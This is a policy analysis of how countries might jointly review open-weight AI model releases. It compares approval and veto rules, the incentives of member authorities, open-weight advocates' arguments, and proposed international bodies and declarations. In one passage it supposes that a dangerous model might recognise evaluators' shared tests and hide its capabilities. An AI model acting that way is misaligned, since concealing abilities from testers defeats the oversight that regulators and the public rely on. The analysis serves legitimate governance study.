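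*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that single approval can fail even when every government means well. In its model, several agents can each take an action that affects everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic agent decides for the whole group. If the action is harmful by one standard deviation of the error, a single agent wrongly goes ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is about half with four agents and 82 per cent with ten.

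One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two European rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland, and nobody could get rid of them.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents defer to laws or institutions that prevent unilateral action. They point out that national laws don't help with international problems, because the country that judges an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it. Open-weight releases already have this problem.

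A majority vote works fairly well in their model if the voters' biases are at least partly independent. Agents can also reduce the problem without an agreement by requiring stronger evidence before they act. In one version of the model, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but the best threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two agents and to one standard deviation with four. An AI authority could likewise tighten its approval standard as more countries became able to publish powerful models. It wouldn't need a treaty to do this, but if it acted alone it would mostly hold back its own developers.

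*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't support such conformity, and Bostrom and colleagues partly concede the point. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Much scientific progress also came from people who ignored their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The historical objection supports keeping the agreement narrow, so that researchers can publish ordinary models without asking ten governments. The objection is weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, since the harm from releasing one such model could outweigh the benefits of a great many useful releases.

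### What if the authorities share a blind spot?

Multiplying the ten error rates in the example gives unanimity a failure rate of less than one in a thousand trillion. That figure isn't credible, because it assumes that the authorities' errors are independent. The authorities would read the same research, hire from the same companies and probably use many of the same tests.

Suppose that 1 per cent of dangerous models have a fault that none of the members can find, perhaps because the model recognises their shared tests and hides what it can do. At least 1 per cent of dangerous models then get out under any rule. With the error rates used earlier, the totals become:

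| Approvals needed | Dangerous models released, with a 1% common blind spot |
|---|---|
| 1 | 42% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 1% |

After three approvals, seven more reduce the risk by less than half a percentage point. A fourth team using a different method would do more good than seven teams repeating what the first three did.

Recognition makes it harder for a second review to find anything new, because countries most easily accept each other's results when they use identical tests. If second reviewers design some tests themselves, they are more likely to find something new, but their results are somewhat harder to compare with the first reviewer's.

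If one faulty test raises the same false alarm in all ten countries, they wrongly refuse the same models, and unanimity blocks fewer than 40 per cent of safe models. If the ten authorities always reach the same verdict, all the voting rules give the same result. The choice of rule matters most when the authorities are good at different things.

### Would members still do the work?

The example treats each authority's error rate as fixed, but the approval rule affects how much effort an authority puts in. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) compares ways that individual contributions combine into a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it.

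A sea wall around an island is the standard example of a weakest-link good. If each landowner builds one stretch, the lowest stretch determines how well the wall protects the whole island. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts. Hirshleifer found that people are considerably less likely to contribute too little to weakest-link goods, because each person's effort matters, and more likely to do so with best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer strongly confirmed these predictions in experiments with people, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*.

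Under single approval, safety is a weakest-link good, because one lax authority can let a dangerous model out. Under a veto it is closer to a best-shot good, because one careful authority is enough to stop the model. This is an argument against vetoes, because countries could save money by leaving the difficult tests to whichever member was best at them. If nine of ten members approved without testing because they relied on the tenth, their vetoes would add no protection.

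The corresponding argument for single approval is less convincing. Landowners each build their stretch of a flood wall because they all want to stay dry, but a government that hopes open releases will win customers for its national AI company has a reason to set a low standard for approval. A weakest-link rule works well only if every member wants the protection and is able to provide it.

### When members block releases for other reasons

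The best argument for a veto is that it would give each country a real say in the risks its people face. When country A approves a model, people in country B bear a risk that they never accepted and can't reverse. Bostrom and colleagues note that it may be morally preferable to give a vote to everyone an action affects, not only to those who can carry it out.

But the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When any member can block an action, the most pessimistic one decides, even if everybody means well. Members may also have motives unrelated to safety. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can block any substantive resolution. The Soviet Union often used its veto in the UN's early years to keep new members out. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia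 and China have blocked resolutions on the Syrian war.

A government can usually find a respectable reason for a veto. When the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the text would impede peace talks. It may have believed this, but outsiders couldn't easily tell. A veto on an AI model would be at least as hard to judge if the government said its evidence was classified.

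Countries may have commercial motives for vetoing AI models too. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit when governments scrutinise open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among the critics who warn that such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant for safety protect the largest companies. A country with a closed-model developer could veto a foreign competitor's free model. It could also offer to drop the veto in return for a trade concession, much as the United States tied Canadian aircraft certificates to approvals for Gulfstream.

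If one of the ten members vetoes 20 per cent of safe models for political reasons, on top of its honest mistakes, a unanimity rule blocks 52 per cent of safe models instead of 40. A rule that requires seven approvals still blocks less than 0.3 per cent, because at least three other members would also have to reject a model to block it.

### The open-weight advocates' case

Supporters of open weights object to vetoes even when members cast them honestly. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from technology companies, compares open models with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet even though many people in the 1980s believed that software would advance only if companies controlled their code tightly. The letter argues that open models strengthen security and let countries run their own AI, and that closed models can also be breached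 or misused. It had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July (Fortune, 2026) and 235, including OpenAI, by 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

Many signatories profit from open-weight models, but a formal model supports part of their argument. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) points out that withholding a model delays only those who can't get a comparable one elsewhere. A state intelligence agency might steal the weights or use a foreign model, but a small hospital probably can't. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a veto prolongs the attackers' advantage.

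Suppose 86 per cent of sophisticated attackers would find a substitute within a year without the release, but only 39 per cent of defenders would. A release would then newly equip 14 per cent of those attackers and 61 per cent of the defenders. These figures correspond to substitution rates (λ) of 2 and 0.5 a year in Commey's formula, in which the share still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). But if the model were five times as useful to an attacker as to a defender, the release would still help the attackers slightly more. Amateur criminals have few other ways to get such a model, so they would gain almost its full benefit.

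Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing a model with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, giving selected defenders early access before publication in 31 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18 per cent, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, and they changed a great deal when Commey widened or narrowed the ranges of the assumptions. The exercise does show that neither "always publish" nor "never publish" follows from the fact that releasing open weights cannot be undone.

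Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects the claim that open models necessarily favour defenders. In a statement for Anthropic, he worried that a capable model might help people turn pandemic viruses into weapons quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He has a commercial interest too, since his company sells access to closed models. But the advocates' case is weakest for dangers like this one, because software companies can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and given to millions of people.

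Advocates of open models also worry about which governments would hold vetoes. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, argues that activists need open models to fight authoritarianism. A government that feared those activists could veto a model because it was useful to them, and claim the reason was safety.

### Countries outside the agreement

A veto binds only developers in member states. Suppose that when members block a dangerous model, there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous one within a year. Even a perfect veto would then fail half the time, and single approval's failure rate would rise from 42 to 71 per cent. This would halve the veto's advantage over single approval, from 42 percentage points to 21.

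Strict rules may also drive developers out. If ten vetoes block 40 per cent of safe models, a company has a good reason to move to a country that hasn't signed. The Next Web argues similarly that restricting a category of capable model takes it away from the people who follow the rules. That is an exaggeration, because even a temporary delay can give defenders time to repair their systems. But members lose access to a vetoed model immediately, and they benefit from the veto only until a non-member catches up.

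### An objection with a deadline

The fourth rule treats approval as the normal outcome and lets members challenge it, as EU countries can do with a neighbour's approval of a medicine. For open weights, the whole procedure would have to finish before publication:

1. The authority of the state of release tests the model and approves it provisionally. The developer does not publish yet.
2. The members draw two other authorities by lot to test the model separately. Every member receives the reports.
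3. Any member may object within 30 days, but it must give evidence that others can check, such as the log of a successful attack.
4. If nobody objects, the approval takes effect.
5. If somebody does, a panel from uninvolved countries tries to repeat the result and decides within another 30 days.

A dangerous model gets out with probability

p_L × [m + (1 − m)w],

where p_L is the chance that the lead authority misses the danger, m the chance that nobody then objects and w the chance that the panel wrongly rejects a valid objection. Suppose that J leads, with its 30 per cent error rate, that only the two chosen authorities might object, and that w is 10 per cent. The risk is then about 3 per cent. If a careful authority leads, it is about 0.2 per cent. Each of the two reviewers would wrongly object to 5 per cent of safe models, so about 10 per cent of the safe models that the lead approves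 would have to wait for the panel. If the panel wrongly upheld one objection in ten, it would block about 1 per cent of them.

In theory, requiring seven approvals of ten does better still. But it takes up to ten full reviews instead of three, and it counts every verdict equally. If one laboratory gets a model to design a working attack and nine others cannot, the model passes by nine votes to one, although the attack log is far better evidence than the nine failures. Sah and Stiglitz's arithmetic assumes that members communicate only "approve" or "disapprove". If the laboratory that found the fault can include evidence with its objection, it can convince the others.

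The reviewers have to be assigned because a lack of objections could otherwise mean that no other member had examined the release. If each of the nine other members independently examined one release in five, nobody but the lead would look at 13 per cent of them.

What the panel is asked to decide also matters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses an expert council that would decide when countries could relax limits on AI development. If the council had to forecast the overall risk of catastrophe, governments might reject its answer because they worry about different harms or are willing to take different risks. A panel on open weights would face the same disputes if members asked it whether a model was safe enough. It could more easily decide whether an attack was repeatable and whether it crossed a danger level that members had set in advance.

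The rule also needs a default for when the panel runs out of time. Automatic release would let a developer benefit from withholding documents, and automatic refusal would let the objecting country veto a release by stalling. The better default is one further pause of fixed length, because a pause is reversible and a release isn't. The model would then be released unless the panel upheld the objection or the developer had withheld something. Members could also suspend a country's right to object if the panel repeatedly rejects its objections as unfounded.

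Security teams could use the waiting time to put protections in place. If they got the model at the start of a 60-day wait, Commey's formula gives them about a 31 per cent chance of finishing before either the model is published or attackers find a substitute. Although that figure uses his illustrative rates for how quickly each side moves, it suggests that 60 days would be useful but often too short.

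### A threshold for the most capable models

Most open-weight models are small, specialised or weaker than what people can already download. Single approval is the best rule for these models because few of them are dangerous, a mistaken approval adds little to what attackers already have, and universities and small companies would bear most of the cost of ten reviews. A model that is clearly below the danger level may not need a review at all.

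Above that level, members could require the timed objection procedure. Suppose developers in member states publish 40 safe open-weight models a year, four of them above the threshold. A veto over all 40 would block about 16. Under the mixed rule, with one review for each of the 36 ordinary models and no second application, the authorities would wrongly refuse about two of the 40.

Both sides of the dispute over open weights might accept a threshold. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Amodei does not want to ban open weights but calls for mandatory safety testing of sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* likewise proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case.

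Commey warns that a capability threshold is an incomplete rule, because two equally capable models may call for different decisions. If attackers already have a good substitute for one of them, blocking it achieves little. If defenders need a year to prepare for the other, 60 days won't be enough. The threshold should therefore decide only which models get the longer review, not the outcome of that review.

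Somebody also has to decide whether a model is above or below the threshold. If the lead authority decides alone, J could classify a powerful model as ordinary, and its single approval would be enough. Members would need to see the test scores behind each classification and have a week or so to challenge it before the developer could publish the model.

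## What kind of agreement has been proposed, and who would join?

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for governments to review AI releases together, and in September 2026 a group of world leaders called for some of this cooperation. The plans cover advanced AI in general and contain little about open-weight models.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or blocs with their own regulators, and not companies or models. It would leave out AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. The scheme would work like this:

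1. The founding states agree on minimum standards for regulating AI that could endanger public safety.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and its own regulator deals with the developers.
3. The IAIO checks whether each state meets the standards, and certifies those that do.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
5. They can also ban exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
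6. After some lead time, the IAIO could make both bans a condition of certification.

The closest models are ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The IMO audits states but can't punish them. Ports, however, can penalise a country that has fallen short by turning away or detaining its ships. Even ships from compliant countries may face costly inspections if they have used a non-compliant country's ports.

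The last step addresses a familiar weakness of sanctions, that every country would like the others to bear the cost of refusing trade. A member that traded with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, which would give members a strong reason to comply. Trager and colleagues also cite research which found that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims.

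Certifying states would also appeal to countries with leading AI companies, because only their own regulators would need to enter the laboratories. Some states are believed to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, to learn technological secrets. A poorer country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor companies on its behalf.

### What would the trade bans do about free weights?

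Suppose a developer in country X, which has no certificate, publishes a powerful model, and a factory in X builds it into hospital scanners. Country B refuses to import the scanners, so the ban has worked as intended so far.

Now a company in B downloads the same weights, retrains them and builds them into its own scanners. The weights don't pass through customs. To apply the ban when B exports those scanners to A, officials would need a record of every model in the supply chain, including the older models that newer ones were built from. Forestry auditors track certified wood from owner to owner in a similar way, but this would be harder for a file that people copy and alter without telling anyone. The ban also wouldn't stop a criminal from using the model to attack B's hospitals, because there would be no goods for B to refuse.

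The chip ban would make it harder for X's developers to train their next model. It would have much less effect on the current one because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, as Trager and colleagues point out.

The bans would therefore have to work by changing what X's government does before a release. In this respect the scheme suits open weights better than ordinary mutual recognition does. A developer that only wants downloads would lose little from an import ban, but X's carmakers would lose a lot and could press their government to supervise the developer.

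However, the IAIO would probably withdraw a certificate only after a dangerous release had shown that X's regulator was weak, by which time the weights would already be public. And if X were a large manufacturing country whose factories all used AI, the ban would cover so many goods that the members might not dare to impose it.

### Recognition, nuclear-style inspection and national approval

*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* proposes letting an AI system certified in one region operate in another, and gives the EU's AI Act as an example of a framework whose approvals other markets could accept. But the Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to seek approval, so most open-weight releases would have no EU approval for other countries to recognise.

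*Towards Adaptive AI Governance* also suggests conditional licences, which regulators would suspend if a system caused too many incidents per 10 million user interactions. But nobody can count all the interactions with an open-weight model, and suspending its licence would not remove the copies people had already downloaded. The paper's proposed financial bond would work better for open weights, because the developer would deposit money before the release for the regulator to spend on repairing any harm. Somebody would still have to show which model had caused the harm.

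*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a system that borrows from nuclear regulation. Each country would first build its own regime, which would require developers to report large training runs and eventually to get permission before deploying risky models. An International AI Agency would then monitor these regimes, as the IAEA monitors nuclear programmes, and in time could inspect data centres. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose regimes the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips.

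The nuclear comparison is useful for thinking about how to detect a new model, because training a frontier model takes a huge, visible data centre full of chips from a concentrated industry. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control have between six and 59 manufacturers each. Inspectors could therefore learn about a large model well before its developer published it. The comparison fails after publication, because people can give away copies of a file and still keep the original, which they can't do with uranium. Inspectors would also miss people who retrained an existing model on a few rented servers.

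Countries can't recognise release approvals until somebody issues them. *Certified Safe* (2024) sets out how the United States could do so, using a process based on the FAA's certification of aircraft:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before training | A developer planning a run above a set amount of computation describes the model, its expected abilities and its security, and asks for permission to train it |
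| During training | The regulator lists the requirements for deployment, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one |
| After training | The developer carries out the experiments and the regulator checks the results |
| Approval | The regulator issues a document setting the conditions of deployment and the safety measures that must continue afterwards |

A foreign authority would find the list of requirements and experiments more useful than the approval itself. Country B could read A's requirements and how the developer met them. It can't do this with the informal American approvals of 2026. B could also ask A to add B's requirements to the list, as EASA does when it validates an American jet. Because the process starts before training, B would have months to prepare its tests. By comparison, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the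 model.

The fourth stage would not carry over to open-weight releases. A regulator can attach conditions to a service that the developer runs, but a stranger who downloads the weights can ignore them, so the regulator would have to assume from the start that users would break every condition. The computation threshold is another weak point, and *Certified Safe* counts it among the five main challenges. Someone could retrain a published model to be more dangerous using a tiny fraction of the computation that would trigger a review.

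### The September call and the Manchester Compact

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its 22 signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks.
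- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore a new international institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring governments together when models reach certain levels of capability.

The last request is weaker than some news coverage suggested. The leaders asked states only to explore the idea, and they wrote "enable verification", which could mean no more than developing methods for governments to use themselves. *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead describes a body that would "verify compliance".

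Stanciuc also noted that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing when the Dutch government published the text on 22 September. Other leaders could still sign. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026) report in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited Canada's Mark Carney by text message within ten minutes. Carney has proposed a global "technology stability" body to help set norms and limits.

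On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. Humans must be able to notice when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public must be able to trust that AI is a force for good, which includes keeping it "out of the hands of bad actors". Publishing the weights of a model that is good at hacking is hard to reconcile with that last aim, but the announcement doesn't mention open weights.

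Neither the September call nor the British announcement provides for mutual recognition, in which one country accepts another's test results or release approvals. The same is true of the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), signed on 12 November. The two countries intend to share good testing practice and knowledge of what advanced systems can do, but the statement creates no legal obligations.

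Burnham did offer to open up the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute to other countries, which could help a recognition scheme get started. A government without testers could use the institute as a shared laboratory. If several governments relied on the same reports, they would have taken a first step towards accepting common evidence. The institute also plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

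Belfield starts with national regimes, whereas Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government wants international agreement on safeguards before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Britain's approach has some merit, because countries that settle common requirements early don't have to reconcile different national laws later. But until Britain has such a law, it will be asking other countries for controls that its own institute has no power to enforce.

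### Who has shown an interest?

The most likely founders are governments that have already signed a joint statement or run tests together. The table compares the signatories of the September call, the signatories of November's Paris Declaration on common evaluation methods, and the ten members of the international testing network.

| Government | September call, as first published | Paris Declaration | Testing network |
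|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finland, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Through the EU |
| Bahrain, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Kenya, Singapore | Yes | No | Yes |
| France, Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea, United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

Only Canada appears in all three columns in its own right. A group drawn from the first five rows would have good testers, especially in Britain, and some developers of open-weight models, such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. It would not include China, where Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are based.

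### The industry letter and the fear of entrenchment

The technology companies that signed July's open letter in defence of open weights would object to holding back releases at all. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task, and that they create competition in chips, cloud services and applications as well as in models. Nvidia and the other signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that premature restrictions could drive innovation abroad.

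A joint review could seriously harm that competition. Open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If open models had to wait another 60 days while closed models went straight on sale, the lag would grow to about six months, and some customers would buy closed models instead of waiting.

Some developers could also afford approval more easily than others. A company with millions of paying customers can spread the cost of lawyers and safety tests across them, whereas an open-weight developer may earn nothing from a download. Large companies also tend to know the regulators and help write the standards. Approval could then protect them from the free competing models that keep their prices down, even if every official acted in good faith.

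Belfield's answer is to set a high threshold, so that only the largest training runs need approval and the rules affect perhaps five to ten very rich companies, for which compliance is a small part of the total cost. This argument was more convincing in 2024. Belfield expected frontier training to move beyond the reach of any start-up, but Moonshot, founded in 2023, now publishes models that are close to the frontier. An approval rule would miss many of the releases it was meant for unless it covered such companies, and covering them would burden young companies as well as large ones.

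Recognition would spare smaller developers ten separate reviews, but most open-weight developers currently face none, so even one shared review would be a new burden. Members could reduce that burden by paying for the tests and by making closed models of similar ability wait just as long. The September call already asks for both open and closed models to be tested before deployment.

The letter leaves some room for compromise. Its signatories support rigorous evaluation and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but they don't specify what counts as demonstrated. If an attack that a model completes in a laboratory counts, a review before publication could meet that test. If only harm to actual victims counts, the protection would arrive after the weights had spread and nobody could recall them.

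### Can a club work without the United States and China?

Perhaps the most damaging objection is that a scheme without China and the United States would govern very little. Chinese developers publish the most capable open-weight models. American companies make the strongest closed models, some of the open ones and most of the chips, and they run many of the hosting sites. If Canada, Norway and Kenya agreed never to release a dangerous model, they would give up very little and be hardly any safer.

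Neither the United States nor China is close to joining. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that the United States sees no need for global controls, while China isn't opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. The September call's request to UN members might therefore appeal more to China than to the United States. Støre told the Wall Street Journal that he heard the American president saying that only beating China mattered. The title of Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the summits of 2026 did not bring the two any closer. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain's G20 effort needs both countries. Both belong to the G20, but it works by consensus, so either could reduce the Manchester Compact to generalities.

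Supporters of a smaller club have three replies.

**Chips.** Belfield treats access to advanced chips as a key reason to join. This would be a strong inducement for a country such as the United Arab Emirates, which signed the September call and wants large data centres. But a club without the United States would have few chips to offer. The Netherlands, another signatory, is home to ASML, the only company that sells the machines for printing the most advanced chips, but the Dutch government has long limited those sales in line with American policy. Threatening to withhold advanced chips would also have less effect on China, because the United States has restricted its access to them since 2022. The shortage is one reason China encourages open releases, so tighter restrictions could lead to more of them. An offer to relax the controls in return for safety reviews would be more tempting, but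 only the United States could make it.

Member countries could agree to limit public contracts to models that one of their laboratories had tested before publication. This would influence only developers that want to sell to the public sector, but unlike a chip agreement, it would not need consent from the United States or China.

Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think that a few major players could start the International AI Organization (IAIO) and that their trade bans would lead other countries to join. Drug regulation offers some support for this, since PIC/S, a group of drug inspectorates, and ICH, which harmonises drug standards, both started small and grew.

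These precedents are less helpful than they look. PIC/S grew mostly after it stopped requiring members to accept each other's findings. ICH's founders were Europe, Japan and the United States, whose markets no large drug company could ignore, so outsiders had good reason to adopt their rules. A club of willing middle-sized countries would resemble ICH without the United States. It could still grow by offering useful services such as good tests and early warnings, but countries that joined for the warnings would not have agreed to let anyone delay releases by their own developers.

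### Three designs compared

The proposals can be reduced to three designs, which ask for very different amounts of commitment.

| Design | What it needs | What it would stop | How a lenient member could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of test results only | Comparable tests, early access to models and a secure way to share logs | Nothing directly; it gives members evidence for their own decisions | It tests gently and reports no danger, or ignores a warning and lets its developer publish |
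| Recognition of release approvals among a few states | A law in each member that can delay a release, an agreed danger level and a rule for disputes | Dangerous releases by developers in those states | It approves a dangerous model, or classes it as ordinary to avoid a second review |
| A central body that certifies states | A treaty, auditors and members willing to cut off trade | Releases from any state that values the trade more than the release | It passes good laws and doesn't enforce them, or is too important a trading partner to lose its certificate |

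The first design could start with the network's existing members and would be harmed least by a lenient one. If one laboratory's tests are too lenient, others can repeat them, provided that the developer gives them access in time. The damage is also limited because no country has promised to act on the result.

Recognising each other's release approvals could prevent a publication, but it would also mean that members accept each other's mistakes. A second review and a deadline for objections would help members catch some of them. Neither would help if a member let one of its developers upload the model before the review had finished, so the agreement would also need a penalty, such as excluding that developer from public contracts in every other member state.

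A central body is the only one of the three designs that could put pressure on countries outside the founding group. It would also take the longest to build, and Belfield thinks institutions of this kind may take years or decades. An audit of a country's laws would not show whether a particular model due for release next week was dangerous. The IAIO would need the first design's test results to identify a dangerous model, and the second design's power to delay its release.
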